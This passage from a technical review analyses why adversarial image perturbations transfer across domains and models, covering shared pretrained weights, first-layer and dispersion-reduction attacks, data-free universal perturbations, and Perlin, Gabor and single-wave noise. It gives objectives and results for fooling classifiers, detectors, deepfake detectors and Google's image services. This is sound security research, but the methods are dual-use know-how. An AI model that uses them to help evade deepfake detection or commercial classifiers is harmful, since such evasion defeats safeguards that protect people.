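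| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 16.4% / 3.3% | 38.6% / 21.0% | 31.7% / 17.2% |

Removing all shared training images hardly changed the error rate, but it lowered targeted success from 60.8% to 45.8% for the attack on one intermediate layer. Features that cause a classifier to make errors therefore seem to be more widely shared than those that lead it to a particular answer, although both training sets consist of ordinary photographs and have many labels in common.

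Adding the output layer to the attack raised targeted success by 8.6 points when the surrogate had the victim's labels and by 4.3 when it had partly different ones. But adding that layer lowered targeted success by 3.8 points when the surrogate had all 1,000 ImageNet labels. That surrogate had seen the victim's training images, so unfamiliar images can't explain the drop. These results fit Yosinski and colleagues' claim that the last layers are specific to the labels.

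It is harder to explain why the ImageNet surrogate caused far fewer errors overall than the surrogate trained on A. Its training images were more varied than those of either other surrogate and included all of the victim's, so it should have learned plenty of general features. Its attacks may have been weaker because its target was a narrow class, such as a single bird species, while the victim recognised only birds in general. Attacking five intermediate layers together narrowed the gap, with error rates of 59.2% for the ImageNet surrogate and 76.5% for the one trained on A.

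In the opposite direction, a surrogate trained on fewer classes did worse. Attacking one intermediate layer of the surrogate trained on A caused a DenseNet-121 trained on all of ImageNet to make errors on 53.8% of images, compared with 75.8% for a surrogate trained on a larger set of 20 broad classes. These tests vary the number of layers attacked, not their depth, so they don't show whether the best single layer gets closer to the input as the labels diverge.

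## When surrogate and victim share pretrained weights

The early-layer explanation is about features that networks learned separately. If surrogate and victim started from the same pretrained network, an attack may work simply because the victim contains a near copy of the surrogate's layers. In that case, the attack would work even if separately trained networks had nothing in common.

In an intermediate case, two developers pretrain networks of different designs on ImageNet and fine-tune them for different tasks. The networks can't share weights because their layers have different shapes, but both learned their first features from the same photographs. An attack transferred from one to the other is therefore less cross-domain than it would seem from their final tasks.

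### Attacks through a public parent

Many pretrained networks are public, so an attacker can download the one a victim was built from (the *parent*) and use it as the surrogate. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who wants perturbations that work on any network built from the parent, whatever its task.

The simplest victims have frozen pretrained layers and a newly trained final layer. In *Headless Horseman* (2020), Abdelkader and colleagues built such a victim from an ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained its final layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Their attack uses no CIFAR-10 labels. It uses the original ResNet-50 to rank the ImageNet classes by how well they fit the image, picks one, and takes gradient steps that push that network's output towards the chosen class. With a perturbation budget of 8, 80 steps raised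 the victim's error from 22.1% to 66.2%. Gaussian noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.4%, so noise alone can account for about half of the increase.

Although the paper calls the attacked network ResNet-50 in one sentence and ResNet-18 in the next, it describes the surrogate and victim as using the same feature extractor. The attacker therefore knows every layer of the victim except the last. A successful attack in this setting doesn't show that separately trained networks share features. It also doesn't show that early layers play a special role in transfer, because the late layers are identical too.

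Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, exploited a late layer directly. Their victims recognise between 5 and 20 people and consist of VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network, with a new final layer. VGG-Face passes 4,096 numbers to that layer. The attack builds an image that makes one of these numbers, the *i*-th, very large and the rest zero or less, by minimising

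$$\gamma\,\big(F_i(x)-1000\big)^2+\beta\sum_{l\neq i}\mathrm{relu}\big(F_l(x)\big)^2$$

where *F* stands for the 4,096 numbers and *γ* and *β* set the balance between the two goals. The "relu" function is the rectifier, so the attack ignores numbers that are already negative.

For each person, the new final layer computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, and a softmax turns these sums into probabilities. Suppose there are two people, and the weight on the *i*-th number is 0.01 higher for the first. On an ordinary photograph, the largest of the 4,096 numbers is about 24. If the *i*-th number had that value, it would separate the two sums by 0.24 and give the first person a probability of 56%. If it were 1,000, it would separate them by 10 and give a probability of 99.995%. Nearly any final layer has weight differences like this, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's classes.

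With five people to recognise, the victim model classified 87.8% of the crafted images as one of them with over 99% confidence. With twenty people, the figure was 79.2%. In a five-person test, the model did the same for 12.6% of random photographs of other faces. The attack can start from a blank image and does not limit how far pixels may change, so the crafted images are not small perturbations. When Rezaei and Liu lowered the target value from 1,000 to 50, close to the highest value they had seen on real faces, the attack almost never worked.

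Knowing the parent model doesn't guarantee a successful attack, either. *Smart App Attack* (2022) reports that images crafted from a pretrained parent's decision boundary worked poorly against flower classifiers built on that parent's features, and attributes this to the difference between the two tasks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 result, where the attack was also guided by the parent's ImageNet output.

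### Perturbations that survive fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes the inherited layers, so the attacker's copy no longer matches them exactly. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) measured the Euclidean distance between each layer's weights before and after fine-tuning in two ResNets and a vision transformer. Layers closer to the input changed less, though the paper shows this only in a graph.

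The measure exaggerates the trend in the ResNets, because it grows with the number of weights in a layer. In a standard ResNet-50, the first convolution has 9,408 weights, and a 3 by 3 convolution in the last stage has about 2.4 million. If every weight changed by the same amount, the measure would be about 16 times higher for the later layer. The transformer is a fairer test, since its blocks are all the same size.

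The attack that Ban and Dong built on this finding is a universal perturbation *δ* that makes the first layer of the parent respond as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert f_1(x+\delta)\rVert_F^2$$

Here *f*₁ is the first layer's output and the average runs over ImageNet images. The general rise in activation is meant to obscure the useful features. A stronger version also computes the loss on images of pure Gaussian noise with varying brightness and contrast, so that the perturbation depends less on what ImageNet images look like.

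They fine-tuned each parent on ten datasets, including cars, pets, food, textures and house numbers. The next table gives the victims' average error with a budget of about 13. The last column shows the first-layer attack's effect on the parent itself when it classifies ImageNet.

| Parent | Clean error | Best earlier attack | First-layer attack | Same, plus noise images | First-layer attack on the parent |
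|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 59.3% | 66.9% | 72.2% | 37.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 77.8% | 45.5% |
| Vision transformer | 12.3% | 77.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

The only baseline adds the full perturbation budget to every pixel value, which barely changed the error. It is a weak baseline because it only brightens the image, whereas random noise would also disturb edges and textures.

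Attacking lower layers worked better on the fine-tuned victims, and attacking the first layer worked best. On ImageNet, attacking the middle layers worked best. In a further test on ResNet-50, an attack on the first two of five blocks caused 72.6% error. Adding the three later blocks to the objective reduced the error slightly, to 71.5%, with a weight of 10, and to 62.4% with a weight of 100.

Shared weights may explain this preference. A fine-tuned victim keeps nearly the same first-layer filters as the pretrained model, so a pattern fitted to those filters still fits. Nakka and Salzmann found that attacks on the initial layers needed larger perturbations, but their victims presumably did not share the surrogate's weights. The two experiments also use different losses, and one uses a single fixed pattern while the other uses a generator, so shared weights may not be the whole reason.

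The last column of the table doesn't fit this account. The two ResNet parents have exactly the first layer that the attack targets, yet they made far fewer errors than their fine-tuned descendants, even though ImageNet's 1,000 classes should make errors easier to cause. Inheriting the layer can't fully explain the damage, and something about fine-tuning seems to make the ResNets more fragile.

Ban and Dong explain the contrast through *gradient alignment*, the average cosine similarity between the gradients that different images produce. For ResNet-101, it is 0.61 with the first-layer attack and close to zero with standard universal attacks. When alignment is high, the gradients push the perturbation in much the same direction for every image, so they probably do the same for images from a new task. Ban and Dong report that alignment correlates with success on fine-tuned victims, but this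 depends on one attack, and the correlation is slightly negative among the other seven they list.

The damage also varied widely between victims with the same parent as the surrogate, and some were nearly unharmed. The stronger attack on ResNet-101's descendants caused 94.2% error on cars, 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and 11.4% on house numbers. With ResNet-50 as the parent, the same attack caused errors on more than half of the images in both CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset.

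*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) objects that these perturbations rely heavily on the pretraining dataset, and presents an attack on texture instead. According to *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), this attack alters an image's high-frequency components and needs no information about the pretraining data. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because on ResNet-101, using both ImageNet and noise images improved the first-layer attack by only 1.52% over noise images alone.

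### Retraining the victim's layers

If the attack works through inherited layers, changing them should protect the victim. Rezaei and Liu tested this by fine-tuning more of VGG-Face's layers when they trained a victim, starting with those nearest the output. The attack became less effective as more layers were fine-tuned, though it still worked. They report the results only in a graph. The early layers changed only when all the later ones did too, so the test can't isolate the early layers' contribution.

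They also added new layers on top of the frozen ones. Going from one new layer to three lowered the success rate only slightly, from 87.8% to 85.7%, but raised the average number of images needed to trigger all five people's classes from 48 to 257. Extra layers spread the single large value over more units, which makes some classes harder to reach.

Ban and Dong found that longer fine-tuning on STL-10 made the victim more vulnerable, even though it takes the victim further from the parent. After five passes through the training data, the victim correctly labelled 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of attacked ones. After nineteen passes, it correctly labelled 97.0% and 29.0%. Either the early layers had stopped changing by then, or the later layers had come to depend more heavily on the features that the attack disturbs. The result shows that distance from the parent is a poor guide to safety,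 though it doesn't show which explanation is right.

A victim fine-tuned from the attacker's surrogate can still resist the attack, and its training method matters much more than its training time. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, cut the error caused by the stronger first-layer attack from 77.8% to 30.0%. Most other attacks gave nearly the same figure, so much of that 30% may be error that the model makes even on unattacked images. Using adversarial training only on the parent, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, gave 68.9% error.

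None of these experiments changes only the early layers. The networks from Yosinski and colleagues would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could compute perturbations on the network trained on task A, then use them to attack two networks trained on task B: A3B, whose first three layers were copied from the task A network, and B3B, whose first three were copied from another network trained on B. Both keep the copied layers frozen and retrain the later ones, so any extra damage to A3B would come from the layers copied from A. If the attack damaged B3B nearly as much, that would be strong evidence that the two tasks had independently produced similar early features.

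### Which networks began with ImageNet weights

The main cross-domain studies differ in whether ancestry could have affected them.

| Network | Role | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet, for chest X-rays | Surrogate | ImageNet |
| Bird, car and aircraft classifiers (DCL) | Victims | Very probably ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and house-number classifiers | Victims | Uncertain, probably random |
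| Comics, flower, bird and food classifiers in *CDTA* | Victims | Random |

#### The X-ray surrogate

Naseer and colleagues used CheXNet as their X-ray surrogate. *CheXNet* (2017) states that the network was initialized with weights pretrained on ImageNet. Unless Naseer and colleagues retrained it differently, the best-known attack from X-rays to photographs came from a network that had already learned from photographs. Fine-tuning may have left much of that learning in place, since Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of medical networks stayed closest to their pretrained values.

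The ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest victim to fool, although shared pretrained weights should have made it the easiest. CheXNet is also a DenseNet-121, so it was fine-tuned from either this network or a close relative of it. Subtracting the fooling rate of Gaussian noise with the same budget changes the results somewhat. The next table gives the differences, in percentage points, for the generator trained on comics.

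| Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 27.1 |
| 32 | 26.8 | 24.7 | 32.0 |

DenseNet-121 comes first only at the largest budget, where noise alone fools VGG-19 so often that the attack has less room to improve on it. The generator also targets CheXNet's output, which comes from the layers that fine-tuning changes most. An attack on its early layers would better test the effect of shared pretrained weights. Repeating the experiment with an X-ray network trained from random weights would show how much of the transfer depends on ImageNet pretraining.

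#### The bird, car and aircraft victims

Zhang and colleagues used victims trained with DCL, a method for telling apart similar classes that Chen and colleagues published in 2019. These victims very probably started from ImageNet weights, though the evidence is indirect. *Interpretable Attention Guided Network for Fine-grained Visual Classification* (2021) trains ResNet-50, one of the same backbones, on images of the same size. It starts from ImageNet weights and calls its settings standard in the literature.

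None of the victims can share weights with the surrogates, which were VGG, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 networks. This is the in-between case, in which surrogate and victim share only the pretraining photographs. It would explain why the feature-based attack did slightly more damage to ResNet-50 victims on birds, cars and aircraft than on ImageNet, which is a suspiciously good result. Each bird, car or aircraft victim would be an ImageNet ResNet-50 with further training, so the attack would only have to transfer between architectures in the middle layers. Ban and Dong's results also suggest that fine-tuning could make the victim more fragile.

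Shared pretrained weights would also explain why attacks on the surrogate's output lost much of their effect on the same victims. Fine-tuning replaces the final layer and changes the late layers most, so little of what an output-based attack exploits would remain. In the opposite direction, perturbations computed on a bird classifier worked well against ImageNet networks but poorly against CIFAR-10 and house-number networks. This would be expected if the bird classifier was pretrained on ImageNet.

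#### The small-image victims and *CDTA*

The classifiers for CIFAR, STL-10 and house numbers come from pytorch-playground, a public code collection, and are probably small networks trained from random weights. The house-number and STL-10 classifiers lost far less accuracy to the basic attack of Zhang and colleagues than the bird, car and aircraft classifiers did, which is consistent with shared pretrained weights helping the attack transfer. But the CIFAR-100 classifier lost more accuracy than the bird, car and aircraft classifiers did on average, and if it started from random weights, shared pretrained weights can't explain its loss.

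*CDTA* gives firmer evidence that attacks can succeed without shared pretraining, because its victims all started from random weights. But it included no victims with ImageNet weights, so its success rates don't show how much weaker transfer becomes when pretraining is not shared. Measuring this directly would require testing the same perturbations on two sets of victims with the same architecture and task, one starting from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights.

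### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira come closest to that comparison in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026). They trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated ones, combining six backbones (three convolutional and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping or face editing, and the fifth combined all four.

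The team used two attacks to perturb 2,000 manipulated images against each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8, and tested the results on all the other detectors. This gives 3,540 ordered surrogate-victim pairs per attack. An attack succeeds when a victim that classified the original image as fake classifies the perturbed version as real. The victims all have the same two labels, so the domains differ only in their images.

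The first attack, AutoAttack, combines three standard methods. The second, CW-EOT, averages the surrogate's response over ten randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image at every step. Both fooled the surrogate almost every time, but on average they fooled other detectors on only 7.2% and 19.5% of images, respectively.

Mamede and colleagues tested what raises transfer by comparing pairs that share one characteristic with pairs that don't, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows the increase in success rate in percentage points.

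| Shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant. A shared backbone matters most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data matter most for CW-EOT. CW-EOT perturbations must survive small rotations and shifts, so they can't depend on the exact alignment of pixels. This may force them to use patterns that networks learn from the data, which would leave them less tied to one network design. Mamede and colleagues similarly suggest that the attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, such as similar decision boundaries in networks with the same backbone and overlapping features in networks trained on the same data. They didn't measure gradients or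 activations, so this remains a conjecture, and the study doesn't show whether early or late layers are responsible.

Most of the pretraining effect does not depend on inherited weights. The effect is an average over 870 comparisons, each of which fixes the backbone and training set on both sides. Surrogate and victim have different backbones in 750 of these and the same backbone in 120. With CW-EOT, even if shared pretraining had raised success by the maximum of 100 points in all 120, the average gain in the other 750 would still have to be more than 8 points. Learning from the same pretraining images therefore helps an attack even when the models cannot share weights, which supports the suspicion about the bird, car and aircraft victims. With AutoAttack, the 120 same-backbone comparisons could account for most of the effect, so inherited weights may matter more there.

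The backbone effect also mixes shared design with shared pretraining. In 40 of its 90 comparisons, the two detectors had the same kind of pretraining, so pairs with a common backbone presumably started from the same weights. Separate figures for the other 50 comparisons would show how much of the effect comes from design alone.

Shared training data doesn't always improve transfer. CW-EOT attacks succeeded on 21% of images when surrogate and victim were both trained on face editing, but on only 13% to 14% when one was trained on face editing and the other on all four manipulations, even though the larger training set contains the smaller. The team trained each detector only once, so chance differences between training runs could affect the results for individual pairs.

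When surrogate and victim had different pretraining, average success was 2% to 3% with AutoAttack and 6% to 12% with CW-EOT. The paper also reports 64.5% success in a test that excludes surrogates with the victim's backbone or full training set. An image counts as a success in that test if any eligible surrogate fools the victim with either attack, which allows at least 60 attempts per image. The test also includes surrogates that share the victim's pretraining, so it doesn't measure transfer between detectors that learned their early features from different images.

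## Perturbations made without labels, without training images or for another kind of task

If disturbing generic image features is enough to cause errors, an attacker should need neither the victim's labels nor its training images. The same perturbation should also harm networks that do something other than classify. Researchers have tested this by denying the attacker first the labels, then the images, then the trained classifier and finally the surrogate itself. Attacks of every kind still do damage. The early-layer explanation doesn't easily account for the attacks that use no surrogate, because it relies on features that the surrogate and victim share.

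### Flattening a feature map to attack detectors

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, proposed an attack that uses neither labels nor the surrogate's output. Lowering the contrast of a photograph makes objects hard to see, and they reasoned that lowering the "contrast" of a feature map should have a similar effect on a network. Their attack takes 100 gradient steps on each image to solve

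$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{Std}\big(f_k(x')\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*′) stands for the activations at layer *k* and Std is their standard deviation.

Suppose a later unit detects something by computing a weighted sum *y* = *w*·*a* of the activations *a*. A small step that reduces their standard deviation changes the sum by

$$\Delta y\ \propto\ -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

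When the unit's pattern is present, large activations tend to coincide with large weights, so the covariance is positive and *y* falls. This is true whatever the unit is for, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's task.

The argument shows that responses weaken, but not that the answer changes. For example, activations of 6, 2 and 1 have a mean of 3, and halving each one's distance from the mean gives 4.5, 2.5 and 2. If the first two are the scores of two classes, the first class's lead shrinks from 4 to 2, but it still scores higher. A detector may be easier to disrupt in this way, because it normally reports an object only when a score exceeds a threshold.

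Attacking VGG-16's middle layers worked best, and Lu and colleagues chose conv3-3, the convolution just before the layer that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The standard deviation also fell most in the middle layers, because the perturbation budget limits how far it can fall near the input and it is already small near the output. This supports the idea that the best layer is a compromise between how general its features are and how much a small perturbation can change them.

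The next table shows results for 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16. Each score is an average over three surrogates, all ImageNet classifiers, and over the victims, which are either five detectors or two segmentation networks. The score treats each victim's predictions on clean images as correct, so a victim whose predictions did not change under attack would score 100.

| Attack (100 steps) | What it disturbs in the classifier | Detectors | Segmentation networks |
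|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Output | 13.3 | 22.6 |
| DIM | Output, with random image transformations | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Dispersion reduction | One middle layer | 7.4 | 16.9 |

Dispersion reduction lowers the detectors' scores most, but plain PGD already takes 87 of the 100 points from them. Nakka and Salzmann's detector results were similar. The main comparison in the dispersion reduction paper overstates the method's advantage. On two detection datasets, the paper reports an average precision of 12.8 after dispersion reduction and 16.7 after the best earlier attack, but the 16.7 averages runs of 20 and 100 steps. With 100 steps, the earlier attack's average is 14.7. The tables include no noise baseline, and most of the attacked models have ResNet backbones, which commonly start from ImageNet weights.

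The attack also worked on Google's commercial image services, whose design and training are secret. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and 100 images per service, the labelling service kept its original top label for 23% of images, and the text reader recognised 4.1% of the words it had read before the attack. With DIM, the figures were 39% and 16.1%.

### Universal perturbations from 64 photographs

A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one from 64 unlabelled photographs. For a small perturbation *δ*, the change at layer *i* is roughly *J*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)*δ*, where the Jacobian matrix *J*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) records how strongly each activation responds to each pixel value. They look for the pattern that changes the layer most over all 64 images:

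$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{64}\lVert J_i(x_j)\,\delta\rVert_q^q\quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\epsilon$$

The exponent *q*, set to 10, gives most weight to the largest changes in activations. The solution is called a singular vector of the Jacobian. To find it, the method starts with an arbitrary pattern, applies the Jacobian to get the change in activations, applies the transpose to get back to pixels, and keeps only the signs. Repeating these steps strengthens the part of the pattern that the layer amplifies most.

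With a budget of 10, the best pattern for VGG-19 changed the labels of 60% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. It came from the second pooling layer, which follows the first four of the network's 16 convolutions. Patterns from the next three convolutions had fooling rates between 33% and 52%. In ResNet-50, the rate was 44% for the first layer and 34% or 35% for three later layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets conclude that layers near the input work better, though they report fooling rates for only four layers per network. In most other experiments, deeper layers worked better. A fixed pattern can't adapt to the objects in each image, which may be why it gains less from layers that respond to objects.

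The VGG-19 pattern was also the most effective against the other networks. It fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, compared with 52% and 44% for the best patterns computed on those networks themselves. If transfer depended on a close match between surrogate and victim, each network's own pattern should have been the most effective against it. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges, so adding edge-like noise is likely to ruin the prediction. This is a form of the early-layer explanation, but it implies that edge-like noise from any source would work.

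### Universal perturbations without images

Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, removed the photographs too. They feed the surrogate nothing but the perturbation *δ* and adjust it to excite every convolutional layer as much as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar{l}_i(\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<10$$

Here *l̄*<sub>i</sub>(*δ*) is the mean activation at layer *i* after the rectifier, and *K* is the number of layers. Taking the product makes the attack strengthen layers with low mean activations. If two layers have mean activations of 4 and 1, raising the first by 1 gives a product of 5, while raising the second by 1 gives 8. The attack uses 1,000 held-out images only to decide which version of the perturbation to keep.

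Perturbations computed this way fooled the surrogate itself on 43.6% to 81.6% of images, with the lowest rate on VGG-19 and the highest on VGG-F, a smaller network. They fooled other ImageNet networks on an average of 41.3% of images. Uniform noise with the same budget fools these networks on 8% to 13% of images, according to Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

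The 2017 paper also tested transfer to another domain by using perturbations computed on ImageNet networks against networks of the same or nearly the same design trained on Places-205, a set of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The fooling rate changed by 4.0 points for VGG-16, 6.1 for GoogLeNet and 18.6 for CaffeNet. For universal perturbations computed from ImageNet photographs, it changed by 18.9, 24.5 and 30.1 points. The table gives only the size of each change, though the text treats them as drops. A perturbation computed without the training images should keep more of its effect if the two networks share features, so the result fits the early-layer explanation. But the similar designs could also explain it, and because the attack excites all the convolutional layers at once, the test can't show which ones matter.

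The 2018 paper improved the attack by adding the perturbation to random noise with the same average brightness and range as photographs, which raised fooling rates by about 10 points on average. The choice of surrogate then hardly mattered for some victims. Perturbations from five other networks fooled ResNet-152 on 34.6% to 40.7% of images, compared with 37.3% for its own perturbation. The choice mattered more for VGG-16, where the rate was 63.1% for its own perturbation and between 27.8% and 55.7% for the others. The same method also worked on segmentation networks, but Mopuri and colleagues computed those perturbations on segmentation networks too, so this wasn't cross-task transfer.

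*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) seeks a single pattern that transfers to new images, domains, models and tasks at once. It attacks CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It reports that the earlier AdvCLIP attack transferred across images, domains and tasks, but not models. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between such vision-language models to the common embedding space their training produces, in which matching images and texts get similar outputs. This similarity would be near the networks' output, so success against CLIP-type models isn't necessarily evidence about early layers.

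### Surrogates that only restore images

All the surrogates so far had learned to recognise something. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, trained theirs without any labels. Their surrogate is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. In training, they rotate the image or shuffle it like a jigsaw puzzle, and the network has to output the original. They also train it on slightly perturbed images, with a budget of 2, chosen to make restoration harder. The attack then looks for a perturbed image *x*′ that the surrogate *F* restores as badly as possible:

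$$\max_{x'}\ \lVert F(T(x'))-x\rVert^2$$

where *T* is the rotation or shuffle.

The table shows the average accuracy of seven ImageNet convolutional networks after the attack, with a budget of about 20. "Plain" surrogates come from an earlier method that trained without perturbed images.

| Surrogate's training images | Rotation, plain | Rotation, perturbed | Jigsaw, plain | Jigsaw, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
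| Photographs (40,000) | 38.5% | 35.7% | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Paintings (79,000) | 36.8% | 30.5% | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Comics (50,000) | 62.5% | 39.2% | 69.9% | 52.7% |

A network trained only on paintings, without labels, can thus produce perturbations that harm photograph classifiers. Malik and colleagues report that paintings work best, which holds for the rotation task, but photographs did slightly better with the jigsaw task. The comparison also used about twice as many paintings as photographs. Perturbations from the painting surrogate also reduced the average precision of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, from 39.7 to 11.9 with a budget of about 25.

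Restoring an image requires edges, colours and textures but not classes, so these results support the idea that generic features are enough. However, the perturbation budgets are large and the tables have no noise baseline, so noise alone could account for part of the damage.

The training method also matters. For the comics surrogate with rotation, training on perturbed images cut accuracy after attack from 62.5% to 39.2%, although both versions had to learn enough about edges and colours to restore the same comics. Generic features alone don't make a network a good surrogate, as the SimSiam results in *CDTA* also showed.

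### Patterns drawn without a surrogate

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used patterns that film and game artists generate to imitate natural textures. For *Perlin noise*, a program assigns random slopes to the points of a grid and blends them into a smooth, cloudy surface *S*. The attack then passes the surface through a sine function,

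$$G(x,y)=\sin\big(2\pi\phi\,S(x,y)\big)$$

which turns it into winding bands, like the contour lines on a map. A higher *φ* makes the bands thinner. *Gabor noise* is a sum of many small striped patches in random positions, much like the filters in a typical first layer. Each kind of noise has four settings, and no neural network takes part in drawing either.

The team drew 1,000 patterns of each kind with random settings and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16. Inception v3 mislabels 22.3% of the clean photographs. Its median error was 27.0% with random noise, 49.1% with Gabor noise and 57.7% with Perlin noise. The random noise is the stricter kind of control because it changed every pixel value by exactly +16 or −16, so the structure of the Gabor and Perlin patterns must cause most of the increase in error.

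Patterns that worked well on one network tended to work well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80. The next table shows the error that the Perlin pattern most effective against Inception v3 caused on five networks.

| Victim | Clean error | Error with the pattern | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 51.5 |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 50.9 |
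| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.1 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 25.8 |

The fooling rate counts every image whose label changes, including those that go from a right label to a wrong one, so it must be at least 51.5% on ResNet-50. With the same budget, the comics-trained generator built against the X-ray network fooled a ResNet-50 on 51.8% of images. A pattern drawn by formula, and chosen from 1,000 by testing on another network, therefore does roughly as much damage as the best-known attack from X-rays to photographs.

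The Perlin patterns also transfer to object detection. Three quarters of them at least halved the average precision of the detector YOLO v3, while random noise left it at about 0.34. The detector missed people more often than it detected people who weren't there.

#### Single waves

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, used an even simpler pattern, a single wave of one frequency, and derived it from the mathematics of convolution. In one dimension, write a wave of frequency *ω* as *e*<sup>iωp</sup> at position *p*. A filter with weights *k*<sub>m</sub> turns it into

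$$\sum_m k_m\,e^{i\omega(p-m)}=\Big(\sum_m k_m\,e^{-i\omega m}\Big)\,e^{i\omega p}$$

The factor in brackets doesn't depend on position, so the wave keeps its frequency and only changes in strength and shifts sideways. In a stack of convolutions, the changes in strength multiply. If each of ten layers amplifies one frequency by a factor of 1.2 and leaves another unchanged, the first ends up about six times as strong as the second. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that a stack of convolutions without rectifiers or downsampling is most sensitive to a wave of a single frequency. Real networks have both, so the result is only a guide to their behaviour.

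The table shows fooling rates on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10, using the same wave for all four networks. The team chose the wave's frequency by checking which frequencies changed the networks' predictions most often.

| Victim | Uniform noise | One wave | Same wave, signs only | Best universal perturbation made with training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
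| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 40.1% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 39.5% | 56.0% |

Keeping only the wave's signs produces a pattern that changes every value by the full budget. The attack in the last column had access to trained networks and their training images, yet its perturbations did only 1 to 17 points better.

### The victim's own sensitivity

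These results suggest another way for attacks to cross domains. Convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to certain textures and frequencies, so an attack on a surrogate network will tend to find a pattern of this kind. The pattern then fools the victim because the victim is sensitive to it too, and it would do so even if a formula had generated it. The two networks only need to amplify some of the same frequencies for this to happen, even if their filters and units don't match.

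Ordinary attacks seem to find such patterns. Tsuzuku and Sato found that perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method were concentrated almost entirely in the frequencies to which the networks were most sensitive. Nakka and Alahi found that two leading generators put much the same circles on every image, which is consistent with this.

Sensitivity may also explain why the attack by Zhang and colleagues was so effective against a CIFAR-100 classifier. With the same budget of 10, single waves chosen for each network fooled four CIFAR-100 networks on 72% to 96% of images, compared with 51% to 82% on CIFAR-10.

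The cause of the sensitivity is less clear. Tsuzuku and Sato found that fully connected networks trained on the same small images mostly lacked it, which suggests that convolution itself is responsible. But the frequencies a network amplifies depend on its learned weights, and the sensitive frequencies differed between datasets. Co and colleagues attribute the success of their patterns to simple features that networks learn from photographs. If so, training on photographs gives networks similar early filters and hence similar weaknesses. This is close to the early-layer explanation, except that networks can share a weakness while being much less similar than they would need to be to share features.

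General sensitivity doesn't explain why VGG-16 was so much more vulnerable to some surrogates' perturbations than to others, or how an attacker can produce a chosen label. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns, no single wrong label appeared on more than 9% of images. Yet attacks by Inkawhich and colleagues often produced the chosen label even when surrogate and victim shared no training images. That requires the networks to share much more than sensitivity to a few frequencies.

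Scrambling a successful perturbation could help show whether it works because of its frequencies or its shapes. An experimenter could split it into waves, shift each one sideways at random and add them up again, which keeps the strength of every frequency but destroys the shapes. If the scrambled version, rescaled to the same budget, did nearly as much damage to the victim, sensitivity to frequencies would be enough to explain the attack. If most of the damage disappeared, the shapes would matter, and they could have come from the surrogate's features.

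## Other explanations of transfer, and what theory can show

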